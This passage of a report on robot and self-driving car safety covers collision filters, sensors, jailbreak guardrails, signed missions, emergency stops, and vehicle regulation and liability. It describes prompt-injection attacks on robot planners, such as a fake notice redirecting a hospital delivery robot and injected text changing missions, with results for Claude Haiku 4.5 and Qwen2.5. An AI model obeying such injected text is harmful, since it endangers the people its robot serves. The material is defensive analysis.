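Suppose h is the distance between a robot's hand and a person's shoulder, and α is 2 per second. The hand may then approach at no more than αh, which is 2 m/s at a distance of 1 m, 1 m/s at 50 cm and 0.2 m/s at 10 cm. If the model outputs an approach speed of 1.5 m/s at 50 cm, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s, the smallest change that meets the limit. The filter doesn't alter movements away from the person. For a heavy machine that can't slow down immediately, the margin also has to allow for braking distance.

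In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added a filter of this kind to π0.5, a vision-language-action model, without retraining it. They ran 1,600 simulated trials for each method, with obstacles near the objects or along the arm's path.

| Method | Trials without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
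| Earlier filter that protects only the gripper | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| New filter, ignoring the object in the gripper | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| New filter, protecting the whole arm and the object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Much of the new filter's benefit came from modeling the object in the gripper along with the robot's body. A filter that models only the body would let the robot swing a box into someone's head.

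The full filter avoided the most collisions, but the model completed fewer tasks with it than with the older, narrower one. In the group of tasks that varied the object to be moved, completion fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0% with the full one. Some attempts failed because the model kept reaching for an object that the filter would not let it touch. But the share of tasks in that group completed without a collision nearly doubled, from 20.8% to 38.2%.

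Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real robot arm putting a banana into a bowl. The model produced a new plan 10 times a second, while the filter checked movements 150 times a second. The arm finished the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The test shows that the filter can run fast enough on a real machine, but two successes are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

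### When the check uses the same sensors

A filter cannot steer around an obstacle that the sensors have missed. The guarantee in *VLPSA* depends on the map including every obstacle, and Wilkinson and colleagues list unseen objects among the causes of the remaining collisions. If a false laser signal removes a pedestrian from the data, neither the planner nor any filter that uses the same data can account for the pedestrian.

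*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared safety filters that received the exact positions of obstacles with filters that inferred them from camera images. Both kinds reduced collisions, but the collision rate remained high on two tasks with the image-based filters. A test that supplies exact positions therefore overstates how well a filter will work on the street.

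The usual safeguard is to combine sensors that fail in different ways. Glare can blind a camera but not a radar, and a projected picture of a pedestrian does not fool a LiDAR. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They argue that this redundancy, combined with their driving rules, would reduce the driving data needed to support a target of one death per billion hours from about a billion hours to about 100,000.

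How much a second sensor reduces missed obstacles depends on whether the two sensors fail independently. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But if something such as thick spray blinds both sensors one time in 10,000, both miss about 100 obstacles in a million. If both sensors feed the same recognition software, its mistakes can also affect both.

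The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If either sensor can trigger braking, the car misses an obstacle only when both sensors fail to detect it, but it also brakes for false alarms from either one. Two sensors that each detect a nonexistent obstacle every 1,000 miles would cause a needless stop about every 500 miles. If both sensors have to agree, false stops become rare, but an attacker can hide a real obstacle by deceiving just one of them.

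### Limits on speed and force

Some limits don't depend on the robot recognising anything. A motor controller can cap the force of a robot's arm by measuring the current in its motors, even if the cameras fail and the language model is following a stranger's orders. Feng and colleagues call the physical layer the last line of defence and point to ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, which lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate.

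Speed limits are especially effective because a moving machine's kinetic energy (½mv²) increases with the square of its speed. Halving the speed of a 50 kg delivery robot from 6 to 3 km/h reduces its energy from about 70 joules to about 17.

These limits also restrict the useful work a robot can do. An arm too weak to injure anyone may be too weak to lift a patient, and a car on a motorway cannot travel at walking pace. Even a weak arm can cause serious harm if it is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil.

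### Guardrails that judge instructions

A collision filter can't distinguish cooking from arson, because the robot's arm may make the same collision-free movements in both. Some developers therefore add guardrails, separate programs that check the meaning of an instruction, a plan or an individual action.

In October 2026 Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six of them in a simulated home. The simulated robot used GPT-4o as its planner. It received 300 safe instructions and 300 harmful ones, which the researchers disguised with five methods of persuasion. These are some of the results:

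| Guardrail | Harmful instructions that led to harm | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 0% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision: text of the plan | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision: text of the plan and camera image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| EMBGuard: text of the plan | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
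| RoboSafe: each action, with help from a language model | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe prevented most of the harm by blocking almost everything, including 91% of the safe instructions. It also made safe tasks take 4.45 times as long on average. AgentSpec hardly interfered with ordinary work, but most of the harm still occurred.

Llama Guard did better when it checked the instruction before the robot made a plan. Harm fell to 20.1%, and it blocked only 2.7% of safe instructions. It missed more attacks when it was also given the camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household objects in the image make a harmful request look safe.

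Even a false-alarm rate of 2.7% can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one instruction in 1,000 is harmful, this version of Llama Guard would block about 27 of the 999 safe instructions and catch the harmful one about 60% of the time. Roughly 98% of its alarms would therefore be false. Owners who get used to false alarms may start approving every blocked request or switch the guardrail off.

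The six guardrails ranked in the same order with GPT-4o, now an old model, as with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. The study tested persuasion by the robot's user, so its figures don't show how well a guardrail would handle misleading signs in the street.

### Keeping authority away from the language model

A misleading sign can send a delivery robot to the wrong room, and a collision filter would not stop it because none of its movements are dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this by letting the language model propose actions but not decide which ones are permitted.

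The operator's request first becomes a structured mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions and objects, the area and the time limit. The operator confirms the mission and signs it digitally. A fixed program then compares each action the model proposes with the signed mission, and a separate check tests whether the action is physically safe. The robot carries out only actions that pass both checks.

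In one example, a hospital robot has a signed mission to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The model may propose the new destination, but text from a camera cannot authorize a change to the mission, so the robot has to stop or ask. If the notice is genuine, the operator can sign a new mission, and the delivery is delayed.

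Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 trials in which injected text was designed to change the mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of its 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, did so in 86 of 120. The program rejected all 109. In a separate test, all 11 hand-built, physically harmless attacks passed a safety check alone, but adding the authorisation check blocked them all.

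The combined system also accepted all seven legitimate actions in that test, but with so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 35%. The researchers have not yet tested the system on a robot or in a simulator, where it would also have to cope with the robot misidentifying objects or rooms.

This safeguard depends on how the mission is written. During development, the researchers meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out, so the program accepted an injected instruction to return. After they added the condition, the program rejected the same action.

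Signed missions suit deliveries better than driving. A robotaxi company can require a signature for a change of destination, but a police officer's hand signals at a junction carry no signature, so the car still has to decide whether to obey them.

Developers can also prevent the language model from controlling the motors directly. *SoK*, a 2026 review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use large AI models, treats choosing a movement and converting it into motor commands as separate steps. Even when a vision-language-action model chooses the movement, other software can therefore convert it and enforce limits on speed and force as it does so.

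### Authenticated commands, signed updates and separate networks

Remote commands need similar checks. A signature shows who sent a command, but an attacker could record a genuine "open the lid" command and send it again later, so each command should also name the robot it is for, expire after a short time and carry a number that the robot accepts only once.

Updates need a version check as well as a signature, because otherwise an attacker could install an old, signed version with a known flaw. Uptane, a published design for car updates, requires matching information from two separate sources, so stealing the keys to one of them is not enough to install malicious software. Releasing an update to a small part of the fleet first limits the damage from a malicious or faulty version.

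Separate networks keep an intruder in one part of a machine from reaching the rest. In the 2015 Jeep attack, researchers broke into the entertainment system and reached the brakes from there. A gateway between the entertainment and brake networks could pass the car's speed to the dashboard screen but block braking commands sent the other way. The best evidence for these measures comes from cases like this one, where they were missing.

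### Emergency stops

On most factory machines, an emergency stop cuts the power, but a walking humanoid needs power to stay upright. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens conclude in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) that, for this reason, no one can yet certify a humanoid's complete stopping system.

A conventional Siemens emergency stop has an estimated rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. Engineers can use standard methods to assess a humanoid's external safety equipment, such as the light beams that detect a person entering its work area. But there is no comparable failure rate for the software that keeps the robot on its feet.

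Ding and colleagues cut the wireless safety connection to a Unitree G1 robot in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

The stopping time determines how far away people have to be. The standard formula is

S = K T + C,

where S is the minimum distance between the light beams and the danger, K is a person's approach speed, T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for a person reaching through the beams. With K at 1.6 m/s and the researchers' worst-case estimate of 1.1 seconds for T, the distance is 1.76 m plus C. If the robot is walking towards the person, it has to be longer. A factory can leave that much space, but a crowded pavement cannot.

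Stopping too abruptly can also topple a humanoid. If the stop command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes software that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely, so that the software can intervene before a safe stop becomes impossible.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) tested a related system on a simulated G1. The robot stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions. When the system predicts that a stop will fail, it switches to a controlled fall. It wrongly predicted success for 3.89% of the stops that failed. Ding and colleagues point out that such predictions are probabilities, not a guarantee that a certifier could accept.

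An emergency stop also gives an attacker a way to disable robots. The G1 in the Siemens test stopped whenever it lost its wireless connection, so anyone who could jam the connection could stop it. *AuthGuard-R* rejects ordinary actions when its authorisation program fails, so crashing the program would also halt the robot's work. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or calling for help.

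A stop button on the robot should work for anyone, since a bystander may need it immediately and a prankster can stop only one machine. A command that stops a whole fleet should have stronger protection, such as approval from two people. Waiting for the second approval would delay the stop if a faulty update was making the cars dangerous, so a company might let one person stop the cars in a single district and require two for the whole city. A stop command should also make a car pull over where possible instead of stopping in its lane.

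### What each safeguard covers

The table rates how well each safeguard protects against ordinary accidents, deceived sensors, misleading words and takeover of the software. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, since no study has tested all of these safeguards together.

| Safeguard | Accident | Deceived sensors | Misleading words | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime safety layer | Strong for the hazards it covers | Weak if it uses the same sensors | Prevents collisions but not wrong errands | Useful only if the intruder can't switch it off |
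| Different kinds of sensor | Strong | Strong if the attack affects only one kind | No help | Little help |
| Speed and force limits | Reduce injuries | Reduce injuries | Reduce injuries | Reduce injuries if separate hardware enforces them |
| Instruction guardrails | Some help with careless requests | Little help | Partial, with false alarms | No help if commands bypass them |
| Signed missions | Little help | Little help | Strong against changed errands | Partial, unless the intruder has the signing key |
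| Signed updates and separate networks | Little help | No help | Little help | Strong, unless the intruder has the maker's keys |
| Emergency stop | Useful if someone reacts in time | Useful if someone reacts in time | Useful if someone reacts in time | Useful only if the intruder can't block it |

Which computer a safeguard runs on matters most when an intruder takes over the robot. Laflamme warned that an intruder with full control of a Unitree G1 could disable its collision detection. A runtime safety layer on the same computer would be just as exposed, so the layer needs its own processor and software that the main computer cannot change.

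## Who approves these machines and who answers for harm

Giving a safety layer its own processor costs money, and a maker may not do it unless a law requires it or a court might punish the omission. Approval rules determine whether a machine may go into use, while liability rules determine who pays or faces prosecution after someone is hurt. Approval rarely settles liability, because a maker can lose a lawsuit over a car that met every standard.

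### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, NHTSA writes standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard tests how well software drives. Each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply with the standards, and the agency checks afterwards and can require a recall. This lets new cars reach the market quickly, but they may already be carrying passengers before anyone questions how the manufacturer interpreted the rules.

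Tesla began commercial Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit (AQ26002) of how the company had certified the car, which has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates that the audit covers about 1,000 vehicles. A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. One concerns a braking standard under which "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

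NHTSA is asking whether Tesla concluded that rules written for a human driver do not apply to a car without one, and whether it certified cars with temporary controls and then removed them. Removing the controls could break a separate ban on disabling required safety equipment. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) notes that Tesla's guide for emergency crews mentions Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals for testing, but this doesn't show that Tesla used those cars for certification.

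Tesla sent NHTSA its response on Cybercab safety by an extended deadline of 30 October and asked the agency to keep all of it confidential. The agency's chief counsel reviews such requests. As of early November, NHTSA had not said that the Cybercab broke any standard, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*.

A maker whose vehicle does not comply can apply for an exemption, but the exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Elon Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Tesla therefore argues the car already complies and needs no exemption.

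Zoox self-certified its robotaxi in July 2022, and in December 2024 NHTSA reported several apparent violations, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). Zoox then applied for an exemption, and NHTSA (2026) granted one from parts of eight standards, including the braking standard, until 31 July 2028. The exemption allows up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

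The law firm Baker Donelson summarises the exemption's conditions in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Zoox must make trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its vehicles off the road in bad weather and refuse unaccompanied children under eight. It must also report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger. The agency therefore has much more control over how Zoox's robotaxis operate than over cars that manufacturers certify themselves.

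The best argument for Tesla is that a brake pedal adds no safety to a car that no one drives. NHTSA largely accepts this. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles designed to operate only without a human driver, Transport Topics reported. But NHTSA insists that the existing standards remain in force until it changes them. If makers could decide which standards apply to them, only companies that asked for an exemption would face the cap and conditions that come with one. It is hard to see how a car without a brake pedal meets a standard that requires one, though Tesla's legal reasoning is not public.

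Congress could replace this patchwork, but its efforts appear to have stalled. The BUILD 250 Act, a draft bill that a House committee released in May 2026, would require makers of driverless commercial vehicles to write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. According to Baker Donelson, the safety case would have to include a cybersecurity plan and show that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition.

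### California's restrictions and police notices

California requires a state permit for driverless cars, and it used to have few ways to respond to problems short of suspending the permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that let the department instead limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. In November, for example, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. A regulator can impose a narrow restriction sooner because it disrupts the company and its passengers less, but the fault may also occur on roads where the cars are still allowed.

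Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The notice works more like a complaint to a licensing authority than a speeding ticket. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department then investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem.

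Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, CDLLife reported, and give them a way to override the car. Dispatchers waited much longer on Waymo's hotline during San Francisco's power cut. Tesla's guide for the Cybercab describes how crews can move the car using its touchscreen after a camera checks their identification.

### Approval in advance: Tesla Assisted Driving

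In the European Union, a manufacturer needs a national authority's approval before it can sell a type of vehicle, and approval in one member state normally counts in every other. Tesla's supervised system did not fully fit the existing rules, so the company used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, according to TimesLIVE's *Tesla seeks EU nod for self-driving tech* (2026). Article 39 lets one country provisionally approve a new technology for its own roads and then seek approval for the whole EU.

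The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority and data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe. RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly and to submit each software update for checking before release, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*.

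RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define "relevant". Even at the American death rate, human drivers would average 0.16 deaths over 24 million km, so that distance is too short to show whether the system prevents deaths.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, has led the opposition. In a letter drafted for national ministers, it argues that the system should provide a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance features that EU law already requires, without creating new risks. It says no public evidence shows that the system does either. RDW replies that strict driver monitoring makes the system at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems. Even if that is true, it does not show that the system is safer than driving without driver assistance.

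Speeding has been the most concrete dispute. Drivers could set Tesla's FSD to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which ETSC (2026) said breached UN and EU rules. That allowed 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs 31 m to stop from 75 km/h, compared with 14 m from 50 km/h. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla agreed with Germany on a 10% margin and that RDW approved the change in November. In the same zone, the new margin allows 55 km/h, which gives a braking distance of about 17 m.

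A small margin lets a car keep up with traffic moving slightly too fast. But Sweden's transport administration wanted Tesla to prevent the system from speeding at all, so the new limit does not meet its objection. Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, reports that Tesla has also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because Germany's transport ministry considered "Full Self-Driving" misleading. The new name does not change the driver's duties.

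A committee of national experts may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Ireland, with only about 1% of the population, counts as much as any other state toward the first condition, but large countries matter more for the second. If, for example, France, Spain, Poland and Sweden all withheld their support, the other 23 countries would have only about 63% of the population, and the proposal would fail.

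Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch approval, TechCentral.ie reported. Germany has not, but it supports approval at EU level. According to the Danish road authority, if the EU rejected the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would end too.

The European process led Tesla to change the name and the speed margin before most EU countries had allowed the system. In the United States, Tesla needed no approval to release the system, and NHTSA began its investigations after crashes and traffic violations. But advance approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and outsiders can't see the Dutch evidence or Tesla's reply about the Cybercab.

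### Britain, China and the United Nations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, usually the maker or software developer, must take responsibility for how a car drives before the government authorises it to drive itself. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, because the average includes people who drive drunk or while texting. The Act also restricts advertising that could lead people to believe an unauthorised car drives itself. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with earlier pilots of driverless passenger services.

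China also approves models before sale. In December 2025 its industry ministry gave conditional permits to the first two Level 3 cars, one limited to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing and the other to 80 km/h in Beijing. Its mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 add common technical requirements to these case-by-case decisions.

Many countries, including EU members, use United Nations technical regulations when approving vehicles. Regulation 171 covers supervised systems such as Tesla's, and Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping. In January 2026 a UN working group agreed on a draft for automated driving systems more generally. Adoption was scheduled for June and entry into force for early 2027. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the maker's safety management and monitoring after sale. The United States does not use the UN approval system.

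### What security law requires

UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to guard against cyberattacks. They must have an audited system for managing cyber risks from design until after production, assess and reduce the risks to each vehicle type, and monitor for attacks on vehicles already on the road. The threats it lists include false satellite-positioning messages. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new cars since July 2024. In the US, manufacturers have only voluntary federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity.

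The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products with software, including the cloud services they need to work. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to assess risks, avoid selling products with known exploitable flaws, repair flaws during a stated support period and accept researchers' reports of flaws. Hypershell, which makes the powered exoskeleton, told researchers that it was not pursuing such reports. It would have to change that policy to keep selling new products in the EU.

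Since 11 September 2026, makers have had a duty to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first report within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours and a final report later. The software engineer who accidentally gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums would probably not have triggered this duty, because it requires reliable evidence of a malicious attacker.

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that AI has already undermined the Act. A product can pass its assessment and become easy to attack a week later, without any change to it, because an AI agent finds a previously unknown flaw. He cites data in which the median time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. This is a good argument against trusting a certificate for years, but a weaker one against the Act as a whole, which also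 requires makers to keep repairing flaws after sale. Mayoral-Vilches recommends continuous defence by AI agents, which his company develops.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could create a hazard. The machine must also protect its safety-critical software and record interference with it. Some safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour will need an outside assessment.

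| Machine sold in the EU | UN Regulation 155 | Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or robotaxi | Yes | No | No |
| Delivery robot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoid or robot dog for workplaces | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot vacuum for the home | No | Yes | No, other product-safety rules apply |
| Robot dog designed specially for police | No | Probably | No |
| Robot made only for military use | No | No | No |

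The police exemption depends on the robot's design, so it does not cover an ordinary robot dog just because a police force buys it. A household humanoid may fall outside the Machinery Regulation if it counts as a domestic appliance, even though it is much stronger than a vacuum cleaner. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to robots on sale before December 2027 unless the maker substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty applies to them regardless.

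A US Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans the sale of passenger vehicles with communications or automated-driving software linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030. The concern is that either government could order a supplier to spy on drivers or disable cars. Origin does not reliably predict ordinary security flaws, however, since researchers hijacked the 2015 Jeep through weaknesses unrelated to either country. The rule covers only road vehicles, so it does not apply to robot dogs and humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree.

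### One crash, four versions

Suppose a car fails to stop at a junction and hits a cyclist. Who may be liable depends on the circumstances, even if the injuries are the same. The details vary between countries, and courts have decided few such cases.

| What happened | Who is most likely to be liable | Who else may be |
|---|---|---|
| A supervised car missed the stop sign while its driver read a phone | The driver | The maker, if poor monitoring or misleading advertising contributed |
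| A driverless car missed the sign | The company that runs the car | The maker or supplier of a faulty part |
| A driverless car obeyed a false sign telling it to go | The person who put up the sign | The company or maker, if a safe car would have ignored it |
| An intruder took control of the car | The intruder | The maker or operator, if its security was inadequate |

The driver supervising the car may also face criminal charges. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, and killed two people in another car. The Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

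A maker can share the blame when a supervised car crashes, as Tesla did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

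In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million to punish Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The jury found the car's design defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate, but did not treat Tesla as the driver. Tesla blamed McGee and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and no ruling on appeal appears to be public as of December 2026. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, and Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023.

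In the driverless version, the cyclist has no driver to sue and would normally claim against the robotaxi company. That case may be harder to prove, because a human who ignores a stop sign is plainly careless, while showing that software was defective can require expert witnesses and access to the maker's data.

Criminal law fits driverless cars even less well. The employee in the Uber test car involved in a fatal crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the woman its car dragged, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for the report rather than for the driving.

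When a self-driving car obeys a false sign and hits a cyclist, the company's liability may depend on how convincing the sign was. If the sign would have deceived a careful human driver, the car's mistake is weak evidence of a defect. The mistake is stronger evidence if the car was misled by a few stickers that no person would notice, especially since researchers have published such attacks for years. Police may never find whoever put up or altered the sign, so the cyclist's compensation could depend entirely on the claim against the company.

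An intruder who takes over a car may be abroad or impossible to identify. The maker has a weak defence if its server never checked who owned the car, and a better one if the attack was new and its security was good. In the United States, the maker could argue that a stranger's crime caused the crash, but this argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable. No court appears to have ruled on an injury from a remotely hijacked car. Owners of Jeeps with the 2015 flaw sued Fiat Chrysler, but a federal appeals court held in 2022 that they had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue.

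A new EU product liability directive makes the last two versions easier for victims. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and weak cybersecurity as a possible defect. If a defect and an attacker together caused the harm, the maker still owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover money from the attacker.

The cyclist may not know which of the four versions happened, because they can all look the same from the street. The evidence is in the car's logs, which the maker usually holds. Under the directive, courts can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

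### Should the maker count as the driver?

Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen have proposed that courts hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer legally responsible for its mistakes. A cyclist hit by a car that ran a stop sign would then only have to show that the car ran it, not find the error in its software. A 2019 proposal by the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin goes further and would eventually require makers of highly automated cars to compensate people for crash injuries without any proof of fault.

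The maker is also the one that can correct the software, and it has a stronger reason to do so if it pays for all the harm. Suppose better driver monitoring costs $300 a car and prevents one crash with $5 million of damage for every 10,000 cars. The monitoring prevents $500 of damage per car, so it is worth fitting. But a maker that pays for only 33% of the damage would save $165 per car, less than the $300 it spends. Punitive damages, recalls and lost sales can restore the incentive, though less predictably.

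One objection to heavy liability is that it could delay cars that are safer than human drivers. The burden depends on how often the cars crash. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If each crash cost $200,000 (an invented figure) and Waymo paid for all of them, including those other people caused, it would pay about 13 cents a mile. At the human benchmark of 3.77 crashes per million miles, it would pay 75 cents. A safe fleet could probably afford this and would be much less expensive to run than a dangerous one. Small companies might still struggle to insure against a single fault that affects every car at once.

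Another objection is that the maker does not control everything. An owner can leave a sensor dirty or refuse an update, and a robotaxi operator can send cars out in unsuitable weather. This objection is stronger against making the maker bear the whole final cost than against making it pay first, because the maker could pay the victim and then recover money from whoever was at fault.

In a supervised car, the incentive argument applies to the driver as well as the maker, because a driver who never has to pay has less reason to watch the road. Splitting the cost between them, as the Miami jury did, suits these cars better. The case for treating the maker as the driver is much stronger when the car is driverless and the maker also operates it, because nobody on board is driving.

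In Britain, victims of self-driving car accidents don't have to wait for compensation until fault is settled. Under a 2018 law, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against the maker or anyone else at fault. The insurer may reduce or refuse payment to an owner who failed to install a safety-critical update.

This depends on compulsory insurance, which many robots do not have. Florida requires operators of delivery robots to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, far less than a serious injury can cost. Owners of household humanoids generally need no special insurance, so a visitor injured by one may have to prove a defect or sue the host.
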